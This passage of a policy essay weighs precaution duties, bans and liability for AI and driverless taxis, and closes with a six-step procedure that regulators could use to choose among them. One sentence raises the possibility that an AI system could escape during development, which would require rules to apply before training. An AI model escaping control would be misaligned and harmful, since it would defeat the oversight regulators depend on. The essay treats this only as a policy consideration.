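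Suppose a better sensor would cost a taxi company $20 million a year and prevent one death a year. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison that values preventing a death at $13 million would reject the sensor, but the British duty would probably require it. The duty also continues after the company has met every target. With only a limit of 144 injury crashes, a company heading for 100 has no legal reason to prevent the hundredth. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for any member of the public, whatever the benefit. This limit on individual risk protects each person, as the contractualists would want.

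The duty to take precautions works less well when nobody knows which ones are effective. An inspector can tell a taxi company to fit a sensor that its competitors use, but cannot name the precaution that would make a new AI model safe. The duty also sets no limit on total harm, so ten careful companies could together cause more than anyone would have approved.

### Bans, and harm too large to compensate

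A ban is the best rule when the activity itself is wrong, or when no precaution would make it acceptable. Kaminski points out that risk regulation works best on harms that officials can measure. Regulators can easily count injuries from crashes but not losses of privacy or dignity, which they therefore tend to overlook. A ban avoids this weakness, because legislators do not have to work out how many people a use of AI degrades, or by how much, before banning it as degrading.

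A ban is the wrong choice when the benefits it removes outweigh the harms it prevents. If driverless taxis replace human driving, for example, banning them would lead to more injuries. Bans are also hard to enforce against software that people can copy, and one country's ban does little about models that companies in other countries release.

A ban comes closest to working against a catastrophe, because permits and liability depend on learning from harm or paying for it afterwards. The precautionary principle, part of EU law, allows governments to act against a serious danger that scientists reasonably suspect but have not proved. Instead of banning all advanced AI on this basis, governments could bar the release of a system until its developer provides evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards hold, which combines a ban with approval. This helps only if the tests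 are reliable, and only for dangers that begin at release. If a system could escape during development, the rule would have to apply before training.

### A procedure for choosing

A regulator could ask these questions in order, separately for each use of an AI system:

1. Could one failure do more harm than the operator and its insurers could pay for? If so, prohibit the use until the developer has shown that it can prevent such a failure, and do not set a permitted number.
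2. Would the harm be a means to the system's goal, or fall on a person whom the operator knows to be in danger? If so, ban it and give no allowance for it.
3. Are the people who bear the risk better off than they would be without the system? If not, refuse permission or make the operator change who bears the risk.
4. Can injured people find out what happened and prove who caused it? If so, rely on liability with compulsory insurance. If not, charge the industry a levy, pay victims from a fund, and have the regulator test the system itself.
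5. Can the regulator predict the harm and count it? If so, add a permit with a limit, and require the operator to keep reducing the harm below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable. If not, impose that duty without a number, together with a duty to report injuries and near misses.
6. Does the operator want protection from lawsuits? Refuse it unless a fund already pays the people who would lose their claims, and check each year how many of them the fund has paid.
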